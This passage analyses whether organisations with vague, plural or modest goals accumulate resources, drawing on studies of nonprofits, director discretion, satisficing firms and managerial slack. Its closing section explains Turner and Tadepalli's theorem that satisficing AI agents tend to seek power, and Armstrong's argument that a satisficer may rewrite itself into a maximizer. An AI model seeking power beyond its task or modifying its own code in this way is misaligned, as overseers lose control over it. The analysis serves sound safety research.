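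This conclusion may be too strong. *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019) also found no link between excess endowments and programme growth, but it did find that persistent excess endowments went with growth in fixed assets such as buildings. Some of these nonprofits may therefore have been saving to expand. The prediction also explained only about a quarter of the variation in endowments, so some of the apparent excess may have been prudent saving for reasons it left out.

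### How much does vagueness explain?

An organization can clearly have a vague goal with no stopping point and steadily acquire money, but it's much harder to show that the vagueness is the cause. These organizations also have no owners who can claim their money, and many compete for rank, which could explain the pattern instead. None of these studies measured how vague each organization's goal was, whereas Chun and Rainey did measure this for federal agencies.

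The lack of owners could explain much of the saving, even if vague goals have no effect. A company with more cash than it needs can pay it out to shareholders, but a nonprofit has no practical way to return old donations. In Core and colleagues' sample, the median endowment was worth 47% of a nonprofit's other assets, while median cash holdings were 6.5% in an earlier study of companies. A charity with a clear goal, such as vaccinating as many children as possible, would have the same difficulty returning money.

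Comparing nonprofits with each other avoids this problem, since none of them has owners. The median arts organization, whose success is hard to measure, held enough to cover 1.34 years of expenses, while the median health organization held enough for only 0.24 years. We would expect this difference if vague goals encouraged accumulation. But the two groups also differ in size, income and access to loans, all of which affect how much they need to save.

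Duggan's comparison is more informative because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals faced the same change in financing. The nonprofits had no profit goal or shareholders, yet they pursued the money just as keenly. This is evidence against the claim that dropping the profit goal makes an organization less acquisitive, but it doesn't suggest that dropping it makes an organization more acquisitive. The finding may not apply to universities, because it is easier to tell whether a patient has recovered than whether a university is excellent.

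Competition for rank may even have a stronger effect when the goal is clear. Blanchard and Donahue note that published university rankings depend partly on spending per student. These rankings give universities a precise measure of prestige and reward them for spending more. Making the goal clearer in this way would probably increase their demand for money.

The early history of American universities also suggests that a vague goal is not enough to make an institution accumulate money endlessly. Kimball found that the cost per student rose by only 27% between 1875 and 1930, while commodity prices rose by 17% and income per person by 332%. Universities presumably already wanted to be excellent in 1875. Kimball argues that the behaviour Bowen described spread later, as other universities copied Harvard's way of raising and keeping money. If so, the goal had always allowed endless accumulation,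 but universities pursued it only once their presidents had a strategy for doing so.

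## Company directors allowed to serve many interests

Unlike universities and charities, companies have shareholders who can claim their profits. But directors in more than thirty US states have more than one goal, because the law lets them weigh the interests of employees, customers and local communities against those of shareholders, especially when selling the company.

### Two goals and no exchange rate

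The economist Michael Jensen thought this was a mistake. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he argued that managers need a single measure of success, because nobody can maximize two things at once unless the same choice is best for both. Managers with several objectives and no rule for trading them off therefore can't make principled choices, and nobody else can judge their performance.

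Suppose a company has 10 million shares and receives two offers. Buyer A would pay $50 a share and close a factory that employs 400 people. Buyer B would pay $46 a share and keep the factory open. Choosing B would cost the shareholders $40 million, or $100,000 for each job saved. If the directors have to get the best price, they must choose A. If they have to value each job at $150,000, they must choose B. But if they only have to consider both shareholders and employees, they can defend either choice. Nobody could prove them wrong, even if they really chose B because it had promised to keep the chief executive.

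Plural goals rule out some choices. If Buyer C offered $44 a share and would also close the factory, the directors couldn't defend choosing C. But if they could also consider suppliers, and C promised to pay suppliers faster, they could defend choosing C. Directors have to reject fewer offers when they may consider more interests.

Jensen made the same complaint about the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that can rate a business on two dozen measures without weighing them against each other. He called it "a scorecard that gives no score". He proposed instead that managers look after employees, customers and others, but settle conflicts among their interests according to what would most increase the company's long-run value.

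This is a good argument for having some exchange rate, but not for any particular one. A rule that counts each job as worth $150,000 would make directors just as accountable as a rule that counts only the company's value.

### Laws that leave the weighing to directors

In the 1980s, investors bought many American companies against the directors' wishes and often cut jobs afterwards. States responded with constituency statutes, which let directors consider how a sale would affect people other than shareholders. Business groups lobbied for these laws because they helped managers fight off unwanted buyers, and major unions supported them in the hope that managers would protect jobs.

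Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, counted 33 states with such a statute at some point between 2000 and 2019. Almost all the statutes mention employees, customers and suppliers, and many add creditors, local communities or the state's economy. None gives a method for weighing these interests against each other or against those of shareholders. Since 2010, when Connecticut changed "shall" to "may" in its statute, all of them have permitted but not required directors to consider other interests.

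A committee of the American Bar Association wanted to read the statutes narrowly, so that directors could help employees only if shareholders also benefited. Most legal scholars disagreed, and Bebchuk and colleagues found no court decision that adopted this reading. The narrow reading would have made the statutes nearly pointless, since directors could already help employees when doing so benefited shareholders.

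### What directors bargained for

Bebchuk and colleagues examined whether directors had used this freedom to protect anyone in sales to private equity firms, which usually borrow heavily to buy companies and have strong incentives to raise profits quickly. An earlier study had found that employment at listed companies fell by 13%, relative to similar companies, in the two years after such a sale. Directors who cared about employees therefore had good reason to ask buyers to protect them.

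They included every such sale from 2000 to 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and in which the buyer had owned less than 20% of the company beforehand. They left out states that let companies choose whether the statute applied. This gave them 110 sales in 17 states. They read each sale agreement and the documents sent to shareholders before the vote, and recorded how the negotiations went and what each group received.

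The directors had room to bargain. Half of the negotiations took longer than about 172 days. Another buyer made an offer in 44% of cases, and the final terms were better than the buyer's first serious offer in 78% of cases.

| Group | What it received in the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median price 25% above the previous market price |
| Executives | A median of $13.1 million per team for their shares and $8.1 million in other payments; a commitment to keep the chief executive or other top executives in 33% of sales |
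| Outside directors | A median of $8.1 million per board for their shares, and $1.0 million in other payments; seats on the new board in 16% of sales |
| Employees | Limits on layoffs in 3% of sales; temporary protection of pay for those who kept their jobs in 68% |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales, and to continue local investment or charity in 4% |
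| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one sale |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

The sums executives received for their shares overstate their gains from the sales, because these sums seem to include the full price of the shares and not just the profit. At Seminis, which sold for 9% less than its market price, executives still received $3.6 million for their shares. The other payments, such as severance pay and cashed-out stock options, are better evidence that executives benefited. Some were due under old contracts, but in 42% of sales the company changed its executives' pay arrangements in connection with the deal.

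Employees got even less than the table suggests. Pay protection usually lasted a year, and the buyer could still dismiss employees during that time. In 94% of sales, the agreement also denied employees and other outsiders any right to enforce promises made for their benefit.

Heinz was one of the few companies whose buyers made promises to a local community. They pledged to keep the food company's headquarters in Pittsburgh and to continue its local giving. Two months after the sale closed, Heinz announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Its executives received $179 million on top of what they got for their shares.

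### Why employees got so little

Directors may have wanted to protect employees but thought that the law or the shareholders wouldn't let them. Bebchuk and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. Some directors might have misread the statutes, but the results were similar for 37 sales in four states whose statutes expressly deny shareholders automatic priority. Others might have feared that judges would follow a Delaware rule requiring directors who have decided to sell the company to get the best price. Yet in states whose courts had rejected that rule, 95% of sales had no limits on layoffs.

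Directors might also have worried that shareholders, who had to approve each sale, would vote against a lower price. But in 30 sales, the price was more than 25% above the market price and holders of more than 70% of all shares voted in favour. Those directors could probably have accepted a slightly lower price to protect employees, but only two of the 30 agreements had any such protection. One included a promise to keep the headquarters in place for a year if commercially reasonable, and the other included a promise to keep 25 particular employees.

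Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that directors mostly followed their incentives. Shareholders elect the directors, and directors and executives usually own shares themselves. If the directors in the earlier example owned 5% of the company, choosing Buyer B to save the factory would cost them $2 million, and the employees could do nothing for them in return.

The study includes only companies that were sold, so it would miss directors who turned a buyer down to protect jobs. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that directors who cared that much would often have sold on condition that the buyer protect the jobs, and almost none did. Their reply seems mostly right, though refusing to sell may be easier than writing a promise that binds a new owner for years.

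The study also doesn't compare these sales with sales in states without a statute, so we can't tell whether the extra discretion helped executives get more for themselves. They might have done just as well in Delaware, which has no such statute. The finding that the statutes failed to protect employees in these sales doesn't depend on a comparison, because the employees got hardly any protection at all.

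### The case for wider discretion

The best objection to Bebchuk and colleagues is that a sale is a poor test of whether directors care about employees, because many of the directors are about to leave. In an ordinary year, directors who treat their staff or suppliers badly still have to work with them the year after. Bebchuk and colleagues found a similar lack of protection in sales to other companies, but this doesn't answer the objection, because those were sales too.

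In *Stakeholder Orientation and Firm Value* (2019), Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe looked at companies' ordinary business. They counted 35 states with constituency statutes. In 26 of those states, the statute applies to any decision by directors, not just to takeovers. Using data from 1983 to 2015, they compared companies covered by a new statute with companies in the same industry and region that weren't covered. The statutes raised companies' Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the cost of assets) by 3.8%.

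Shareholders may gain when directors no longer have to put them first, because other businesses can then place more trust in the company. Suppose a supplier is considering a machine that makes parts for only one customer. The supplier will hesitate if a new owner could take over that customer and cancel the contract. If the customer's directors can turn such an owner away, the supplier is more likely to buy the machine, and both companies benefit. Cremers and colleagues found larger gains at companies that probably depended more on this kind of trust, such as those with one large customer or a lot of research to protect.

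This evidence is weaker than it looks because the estimate depends so much on whether the analysis accounts for other state laws against takeovers. Earlier studies found small and inconsistent effects on company value, and Cremers and colleagues think those studies went wrong partly by ignoring these laws. They have a good reason to include the laws, but they report that their own estimate moves towards zero without them.

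In an earlier version of the paper, Sepe, Guernsey and Cremers (2018) also reported that the statutes improved employees' job security, but that the benefits were offset at companies with worse conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. This suggests that discretion works well where managers were already trustworthy, and that Jensen was right to worry about other managers.

The statutes may also have changed the incentives that Bebchuk and colleagues blame. Arthur Romec found that after states passed them, chief executives' wealth depended less on the share price. Romec thinks boards weakened this link so that executives would consider other groups more. It might do that, but it could equally leave executives freer to pursue their own interests.

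Another argument for discretion is that pursuing a single goal can do a lot of damage. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) compares companies that maximize shareholder value to Bostrom's paperclip-making machine. One of its examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings that doctors would see. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make a related point about harms that are expensive to undo. If a company earns an extra $1 million by poisoning a river that would cost $10 million to clean, even its own shareholders may wish it had made less money.

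Jensen's supporters can answer that governments should forbid such harms and leave companies to pursue profit within the law. Lipton, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance*, quote the journalist Martin Wolf's reply that regulation alone is hopeless when businesses spend heavily on lobbying against it. Purdue is a good example of this. But Bebchuk and colleagues fear that people who trust directors to protect employees will put less pressure on governments to do it.

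A single goal can be harmful, but this doesn't show that allowing other goals will help. O'Reilly himself says that attempts to add social and environmental aims have had little effect, partly because executives' pay still depends on the share price.

### Would a duty work better?

Most constituency statutes let a director ignore employees, so defenders of wider discretion might say that nobody has properly tried their idea. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that a duty to consider employees would change much, because a director can consider them and then decide against them. Only one of the 110 sales they studied, that of the chemical company MacDermid, took place under a mandatory statute, which is too few to settle the matter. The deal protected the pay of retained employees for two years, twice as long as usual, but it didn't limit layoffs and employees couldn't enforce it.

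Public benefit corporations provide a newer test. Their directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of the people the company affects. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) concludes that the standard legal rules have serious limitations that make this commitment less credible. Requiring directors to balance interests, rather than just allowing them to, leaves the same gap if nobody specifies how much each interest counts.

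*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed Californian companies founded in 2012 and 2013 until 2025, and found that benefit corporations had slightly lower survival rates than conventional ones. Survival is a kind of power, so this is one of the few findings that bear directly on whether companies with plural goals end up with less power. But a company can fail while trying very hard to survive, and founders of benefit corporations may differ from other founders in many ways.

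### Who settled the trade-offs

Directors' own values seem to matter when the law leaves a choice open. In *Shareholderism Around the World*, Adams and Licht asked 1,100 directors from 55 countries what they would do in real legal disputes between shareholders and other groups, chosen because courts had been divided about them. Their answers varied with their personal values and the culture they grew up in. Whether their company's country had a common-law or civil-law system made no significant difference.

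Respondents risk nothing by favouring employees in a survey, however. In the 110 sales, where directors had money at stake, the results were much more uniform. Directors and executives settled the trade-offs in favour of shareholders and themselves. The statutes had named many other groups but gave them no way to influence the decision.

The statutes also shifted some power from shareholders to directors, because a director who wants to turn down a generous offer for the company can now say that it would be bad for employees. That may be true, or the director may just want to keep the job.

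This is power within a company, and it doesn't show whether the company seeks less power over everyone else. None of these studies measured whether companies with plural goals tried less hard to dominate their markets, and there isn't much reason to expect that they did. *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform* (Gatti and Ondersma, 2023) quotes an American Law Institute draft, according to which companies everywhere have the core objective of increasing their economic value, and legal systems differ only over who should benefit. A monopoly can pay higher dividends, higher wages and more local taxes, so shareholders, employees and the town may all want one. Customers would object to its prices, but the only thing directors won for customers in the 110 sales was that privacy promise.

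## Firms that aim for a good enough result

Jensen wanted managers to maximize one thing, and even defenders of wider discretion mostly assume that companies maximize something. The economist Herbert Simon thought that people in companies rarely maximize anything, and instead look for a result that is good enough and stop when they find one. If he was right, a company might stop gathering resources once it had met its targets, and a modest goal would restrain it.

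### Accepting the first good enough offer

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a house seller who decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. To get the best price on average, the seller would need to know how likely each offer was on every future day. The seller can instead start with a high price in mind and adjust it as offers arrive. Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing", and an agent that uses it is a satisficer.

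Satisficing saves a lot of thought. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. But a satisficer can still set a high standard, as a company does if it would settle for nothing less than 90% of the market.

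Satisficing also gives managers a way to handle several goals at once. Simon's rule is to set a minimum for each goal and accept any option that meets them all. Someone choosing a job, for example, might set minimums for salary, climate and prestige. In the earlier takeover example, directors who wanted at least $45 a share and an open factory would choose Buyer B, without having to decide how much money a factory job is worth. Jensen could reply that the directors still have to choose the minimums. And if two buyers met both minimums, the directors would sell to whichever made an offer first.

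Simon's *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) describes an imaginary animal that needs only food. It wanders until it sees some, eats, and then has no reason to do anything more until it needs another meal. Unlike this animal, a company can store as much money as it likes, and what it counts as enough can change. Simon expected people to raise their targets when good options were easy to find and to lower them when good options were hard to find.

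### Targets that rise with success

Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the company on these ideas in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The company has separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and nobody works out how much each is worth. Managers deal with whichever target is causing trouble, so they can meet conflicting demands at different times. For example, the factory may make more goods in spring because the sales department complains that it has run out, then make fewer in autumn because the finance department complains about unsold goods.

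In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two departments agreed on the purpose of the playgrounds and didn't seem to be competing for territory, yet they kept arguing about how to divide the money between maintenance and supervising the children. Nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. The public works official saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

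Simon concluded that when people can't connect a goal to particular actions, they replace it with a smaller one that they can connect. Which goal they choose depends on their experience and position, and he added that "self-interest and power drives" can influence the choice. A vague goal can therefore turn into a fairly clear one, chosen by whoever is in charge of the work.

In Cyert and March's theory, a company that is meeting its targets carries on as before. When it misses one, its managers search for a solution. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017), in *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?*, give the standard formula for how the target then changes:

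new target = α × last result + (1 − α) × last target

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the target follows results. Kuusela and colleagues mostly used 0.75. Suppose a company aims for a 10% return and earns 14%. Its next target is 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 10%, or 13%. If it then earns 12%, it has missed its target and its managers start looking for ways to do better, although 12% would have beaten the previous year's target. Poor results lower the target in the same way. If the company had aimed for 10% and earned 6%, its next target would be 7%.

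Companies also compare themselves with similar companies. If every company in an industry aims to beat the industry's average, some must fall short each year, however rich they all become. This resembles the competition for prestige among universities, except that each company has a clear number to beat.

In Cyert and March's theory, slack can slow these rising targets. If a company takes in $100 million and could keep its workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders for $90 million, it has $10 million of slack. In good years, this money tends to go toward higher pay, extra staff and easier deadlines. Reported profit then rises less than it could have, so the next target rises less too. In bad years, the company can cut these extras without losing the workers, lenders, suppliers or shareholders it needs. Slack still gives the company more resources, but it can build up without anyone deciding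 to seek more power.

### A modest profit goal and a bigger company

William Baumol proposed a different use for the spare money. In his model, from *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), a company needs only enough profit to keep its shareholders content. Once it can earn that much, its managers maximize sales.

Suppose a company can sell 30 lamps a day at $70 each, and has to cut the price of every lamp by $1 for each extra lamp it wants to sell. Each lamp costs $40 to make.

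| The company's goal | Lamps a day | Price | Sales | Production cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 30 | $70 | $2,100 | $1,200 | $900 |
| Maximum sales, with at least $800 profit | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Maximum sales, with at least $500 profit | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 |

The company with the more modest profit goal makes more lamps and spends more on labour and materials. Even if shareholders would accept less than $500, the company wouldn't make a 51st lamp, because the lower price needed to sell it would reduce total revenue. But Baumol assumed that advertising always raises revenue, so the company would spend any profit above the minimum on advertising.

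In Baumol's model, a modest profit goal leads to expansion only because it leaves the managers free to maximize sales, a goal with no stopping point. If they were satisficers about both goals, and wanted at least $800 of profit and $2,100 of sales, they would accept any output from 30 to 40 lamps and could stay at 30 if they started there.

A bigger company isn't more powerful in every way. The sales maximizer employs more people than the profit maximizer, but it charges its customers less and has $100 a day less to spend on whatever it likes.

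Managers might care about sales because bigger companies pay their executives more. Simon thought custom could explain the higher pay, if it fixes the ratio between a manager's pay and the pay of their direct subordinates. Suppose every manager supervises ten people and earns 50% more than they do. A company that grows from 1,000 employees to 10,000 needs one more layer of managers, so its chief executive earns 50% more, even if profit hasn't changed. This gives managers a motive to expand, but it doesn't show that they act on that motive.

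### The quiet life

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed business combination laws, which are different from constituency statutes. If someone buys a large stake in a company without the board's approval, a business combination law stops them from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Buyers in the 1980s often relied on asset sales to repay their loans, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto over hostile takeovers.

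Each state's law applies to companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company gained protection, but both factories faced the same local economy. They made comparisons like this using census data from 1976 to 1995 on the factories of about 1,000 companies.

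Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in the size or investment of protected companies, which should have grown if their managers had wanted to expand them. The yearly chance that a protected company would build or buy a given factory fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of about 6.5%. The yearly chance that it would close or sell one also fell by about 2 points, from 9%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

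Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Productivity fell by slightly more than one percentile relative to other factories in the same industry, and the return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather have a quiet life than build an empire. Closing a factory means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union, while opening one means finding a good project and learning to run it. Paying workers more may help managers avoid conflict with them.

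The one exception was the number of people in head offices and other support offices, which rose by roughly 10%. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building they found. It resembles the extra administrators at universities, and Cyert and March would also expect managers to use slack this way. The managers may have wanted more assistants and colleagues but not more factories.

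These results describe the average manager. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that earlier studies of takeovers, which found more signs of empire building, would naturally have included more empire builders. Even if most managers prefer a quiet life, a few ambitious ones could matter a great deal.

### Were the laws a good experiment?

Dozens of later studies used the same laws to see what happens when managers are safer. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that many of these studies misread the laws. Earlier and stronger laws against takeovers had covered companies in 38 states until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. In Massachusetts, for example, managers were very well protected from 1976 to 1982, lost much of that protection, and gained a new law in 1989. A study that treats all the years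 before 1989 as unprotected therefore misclassifies the years when managers were very well protected.

States also passed other kinds of laws against takeovers around the same time, and many companies had defences of their own. Some companies had lobbied for the laws. The Arizona law became known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found this reassuring, since a law written for one company is unlikely to reflect the prospects of all the others. But the law wasn't an outside event for Greyhound.

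Karpoff and Wittry retested published findings on seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and asset growth. After they controlled for these problems, the effect of business combination laws was no longer significant for four of the seven. For five, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws. Among companies with their own defences, the effect was not significant for any of the seven.

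The outcomes they retested didn't include wages or the opening and closing of factories. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also repeated their main tests using only the years from 1987 to 1995, after the earlier laws had gone, and got similar results. This answers the complaint about Massachusetts fairly well, but not the complaints about other laws, companies' own defences or lobbying. The result for production workers' wages was also weaker than the others, and was no longer significant when the comparison included only companies in states that eventually passed a law.

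Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, goes further and finds little evidence that the laws consistently affected companies. Lawyers have long suspected this, because directors could already use a "poison pill", which dilutes an unwanted buyer's stake by letting other shareholders buy shares at a discount. If the laws hardly changed how safe managers were from takeovers, we can learn little from the lack of growth about what safe managers want. The study that found this lack of growth is therefore only weak evidence for the quiet life, though it doesn't support Baumol's picture of managers who expand whenever they can.

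### Buying other companies above and below target

Another way to test whether companies ease off once they meet a target is to compare their acquisitions after meeting and missing one. Acquisitions are a useful measure because a company that buys another gains control of its staff, property and customers. A simple reading of Cyert and March suggests that companies should buy more when they miss their targets, as part of their search for a solution.

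Dinesh Iyer and Kent Miller tested this in *Performance Feedback, Slack, and the Timing of Acquisitions* (2008), using US manufacturers from 1980 to 2000. They found the opposite for companies below target, which made fewer acquisitions the further they fell short. Iyer's dissertation, *Performance feedback view of the timing of acquisitions, direction of diversification*, includes the same research and reports that companies above target followed a different pattern and that companies with more slack made more acquisitions. Iyer also found that companies below target tended to buy others in the same business, while those that stayed below target for longer were more likely to move into new ones.

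Kuusela and colleagues attribute the drop in acquisitions to the cost of buying a company. They studied 530 large US technology and communications companies from 1992 to 2014, and estimated each company's target for return on assets from its own past results and, separately, from the results of its five closest peers. When returns fell short of the target by one more standard deviation, companies made about 15% fewer acquisitions and sold about 5% more of their own businesses. Verisign, an internet company that had often bought others, nearly stopped when its profits fell far short in 2008, and began selling businesses instead.

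This effect was weaker at companies with more financial slack, which Kuusela and colleagues measured by the ratio of equity to debt, since a company with little debt can borrow more. The same increase in the shortfall reduced acquisitions by 22% at companies with little slack, but by only 10% to 12% at companies with plenty. So a struggling company may still want to expand, but whether it does may depend on its finances.

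Among companies above target, they found no significant link between doing better and making more or fewer acquisitions. Other things being equal, companies that had met their targets were buying more than companies far below theirs, whereas Simon's animal rests once it is well fed.

These findings are limited because Kuusela and colleagues inferred the targets from results and didn't observe what managers were aiming for. A company can meet its target for return on assets but miss a target for growth, which would give it a good reason to keep buying.

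### When companies stop

Under Cyert and March's theory, a successful company can keep buying others. A company that meets its targets keeps its routines, and those may include buying three rivals a year.

Unused resources can also encourage growth. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* connects slack with the "excess resources" in the work of the economist Edith Penrose, who argued that companies grow partly to use what they already have. Suppose a company hires twenty people to integrate a rival it has bought. When they finish two years later, the company can either dismiss them or buy another rival for them to integrate.

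The state of the economy may matter too. In *Corporate Governance over the Business Cycle*, Philippon (2003) found that badly governed companies respond more strongly to booms and recessions than well-governed ones. He explains this by suggesting that managers like to overinvest and that shareholders tolerate it more in good times. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a general preference for a quiet life. Both could be true if managers avoid trouble in ordinary years but expand when a boom makes it easy, though Philippon's model assumes that managers like to overinvest and doesn't measure this directly.

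Competition can stop a company from settling for a good enough result. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that business combination laws reduced companies' operating performance only in industries with little competition, where wages and overheads also rose. Their study relies on the same disputed laws, but the result makes sense, because a company with many rivals soon loses customers if it relaxes. Unfortunately, this means that the companies most able to relax are those that already have a lot of market power.

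Managers who meet a target seem most likely to stop there when the target stays fixed and expanding would bring them more trouble than reward. They are more likely to expand when each success raises the next target, or when they have spare money and another goal with no upper limit. The lamp company's managers, for example, would still want to sell more lamps however low the owners set their profit target.

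## An artificial agent that accepts any good enough outcome

The lamp company's managers kept expanding because they cared about sales as well as profit. An artificial agent needn't have a second goal like that. Its designers could ask it only for nine paperclips. Even then, it might not just make nine and stop, because there are many ways to get nine paperclips, some of which involve far more power than others, and the goal doesn't specify which to use.

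### A pear on the table

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turned Simon's satisficer into a mathematical rule. The agent considers everything it could bring about, rules out any option whose expected utility (its average score on the agent's utility function, weighted by probability) is below a threshold, and picks from the rest at random, with equal probability. Simon's house seller instead took the first acceptable offer.

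Suppose a robot will end up with one of three fruits. A pear is in front of it. A plum and a fig are in a locked store, and the robot needs the key to get either. The key stands for power, because it makes more outcomes possible. The designers will give the fruits utilities of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know in which order. The table shows the chance that the robot gets the key and takes a fruit from the store.

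| Pear | Plum | Fig | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a threshold of 3, the robot accepts only the best fruit, so it is a maximizer, and with a threshold of 1 it accepts any fruit. The average is 2/3 in every column because the robot chooses by utility alone, regardless of where each fruit is. Over the six orders it chooses each fruit equally often, and two of the three are in the store. If the store held 99 fruits and one were outside, the average would be 99%. Lowering the threshold makes more fruits acceptable, but most of those are in the store too.

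For some goals, a lower threshold makes the robot more likely to seek power. If the pear has a utility of 3, a maximizer always takes it and leaves the key alone. A robot with the same goal and a threshold of 1 gets the key two times in three. Designers who chose a harmless goal would be worse off with this kind of satisficer than with a maximizer.

### Why the argument doesn't need a maximizer

The fruit example is a small version of an argument that Turner and colleagues first made about maximizers. For any goal that ranks the pear highest, swapping the utilities of the pear and the plum gives a goal that ranks the plum highest, and swapping those of the pear and the fig gives one that ranks the fig highest. So for every goal that makes it best to leave the key alone, two others make it best to get the key.

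The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man when moving left would take the player straight into a ghost. Moving left leads only to "game over", while other moves can lead to thousands of different long-run situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to these situations therefore make it best to stay alive, even though most of those reward schemes look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

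"Most" has a special meaning here. You take any set of utilities, list every order in which those numbers can be assigned to the outcomes, and count how many orders favour each side, ignoring ties. In the fruit example with a threshold of 2, "most" orders favour the store over the pear because two make the store more likely, none makes the pear more likely, and the other four are ties.

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument works even if the agent doesn't choose the best outcome. The argument requires retargetability, meaning that changing the agent's goal redirects it to a different outcome. Let A be the outcomes the agent can reach without power and B the outcomes that require it. A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if some swap turns every goal under which the agent favours A into one under which it favours B. If there are n such swaps, and they never produce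 the same goal twice, then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A.

Satisficers meet this condition at any threshold if B contains n matching copies of A, as the store contains two single fruits to match the one pear. An agent that seeks the worst possible outcome also meets it, since the worst fruit is probably in the store too. An agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best meets it as well. Turner and Tadepalli proved a similar result for every agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. Real environments rarely contain such exact copies, so the theorem describes an idealized case.

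An agent is not retargetable if it takes the pear whatever its goal is, or if it can't work out how to get the key. Turner and Tadepalli's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with treasure spread over many rooms. A 2015 learning algorithm called DQN wasn't good enough to get out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could send it to treasure in another room. Better algorithms explore more of the game, which makes them easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that agents generally become more retargetable as they become more capable, because much of an AI system's usefulness comes from people being able to point it at many different tasks.

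### What a default can do

Picking at random is only one way to choose among acceptable outcomes. The robot could instead take the pear whenever the pear is good enough, and get the key only when it isn't. Or it could get the key whenever the store holds something good enough. The table shows the chance of getting the key under each rule, averaged over the six orders.

| How the robot chooses among acceptable fruits | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
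|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The pear, if it is good enough | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A fruit from the store, if one is good enough | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The robot has the same goals and thresholds in all three rows, so the differences between rows come only from the default. With a threshold of 3, only one fruit is acceptable, so the default has no effect. Lowering the threshold increases the default's influence, which can be good or bad.

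The counting argument doesn't apply to the pear default because the robot's choice now depends on where a fruit is as well as on its utility. The default also makes the size of the store matter less. Suppose there are 100 fruits, 99 of them in the store, and the best 90 are good enough. A robot that picks at random gets the key 99% of the time. A robot with the pear default gets it only when the pear is one of the ten worst fruits, which is 10% of the time.

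A modest target can therefore reduce power seeking, but only if something steers the agent towards options that don't need power. Such an option is easy to identify when there is a pear on the table. If an AI system is running a factory, its designers would have to decide in advance which of its options don't need power, and make sure that these are usually good enough.

### A maximizer as a good enough plan

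Stuart Armstrong raised a different worry in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could turn itself into a maximizer with the same utility function and let the maximizer carry out the plan. This should work at least as well, because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the agent can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach the target.

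The title is slightly too strong, because a satisficer has no preference between two plans that are both good enough. Whether it becomes a maximizer depends on how it chooses between them. A rule that favours easy plans might well lead it to become one, while a default like the pear would prevent this whenever an ordinary plan was good enough.

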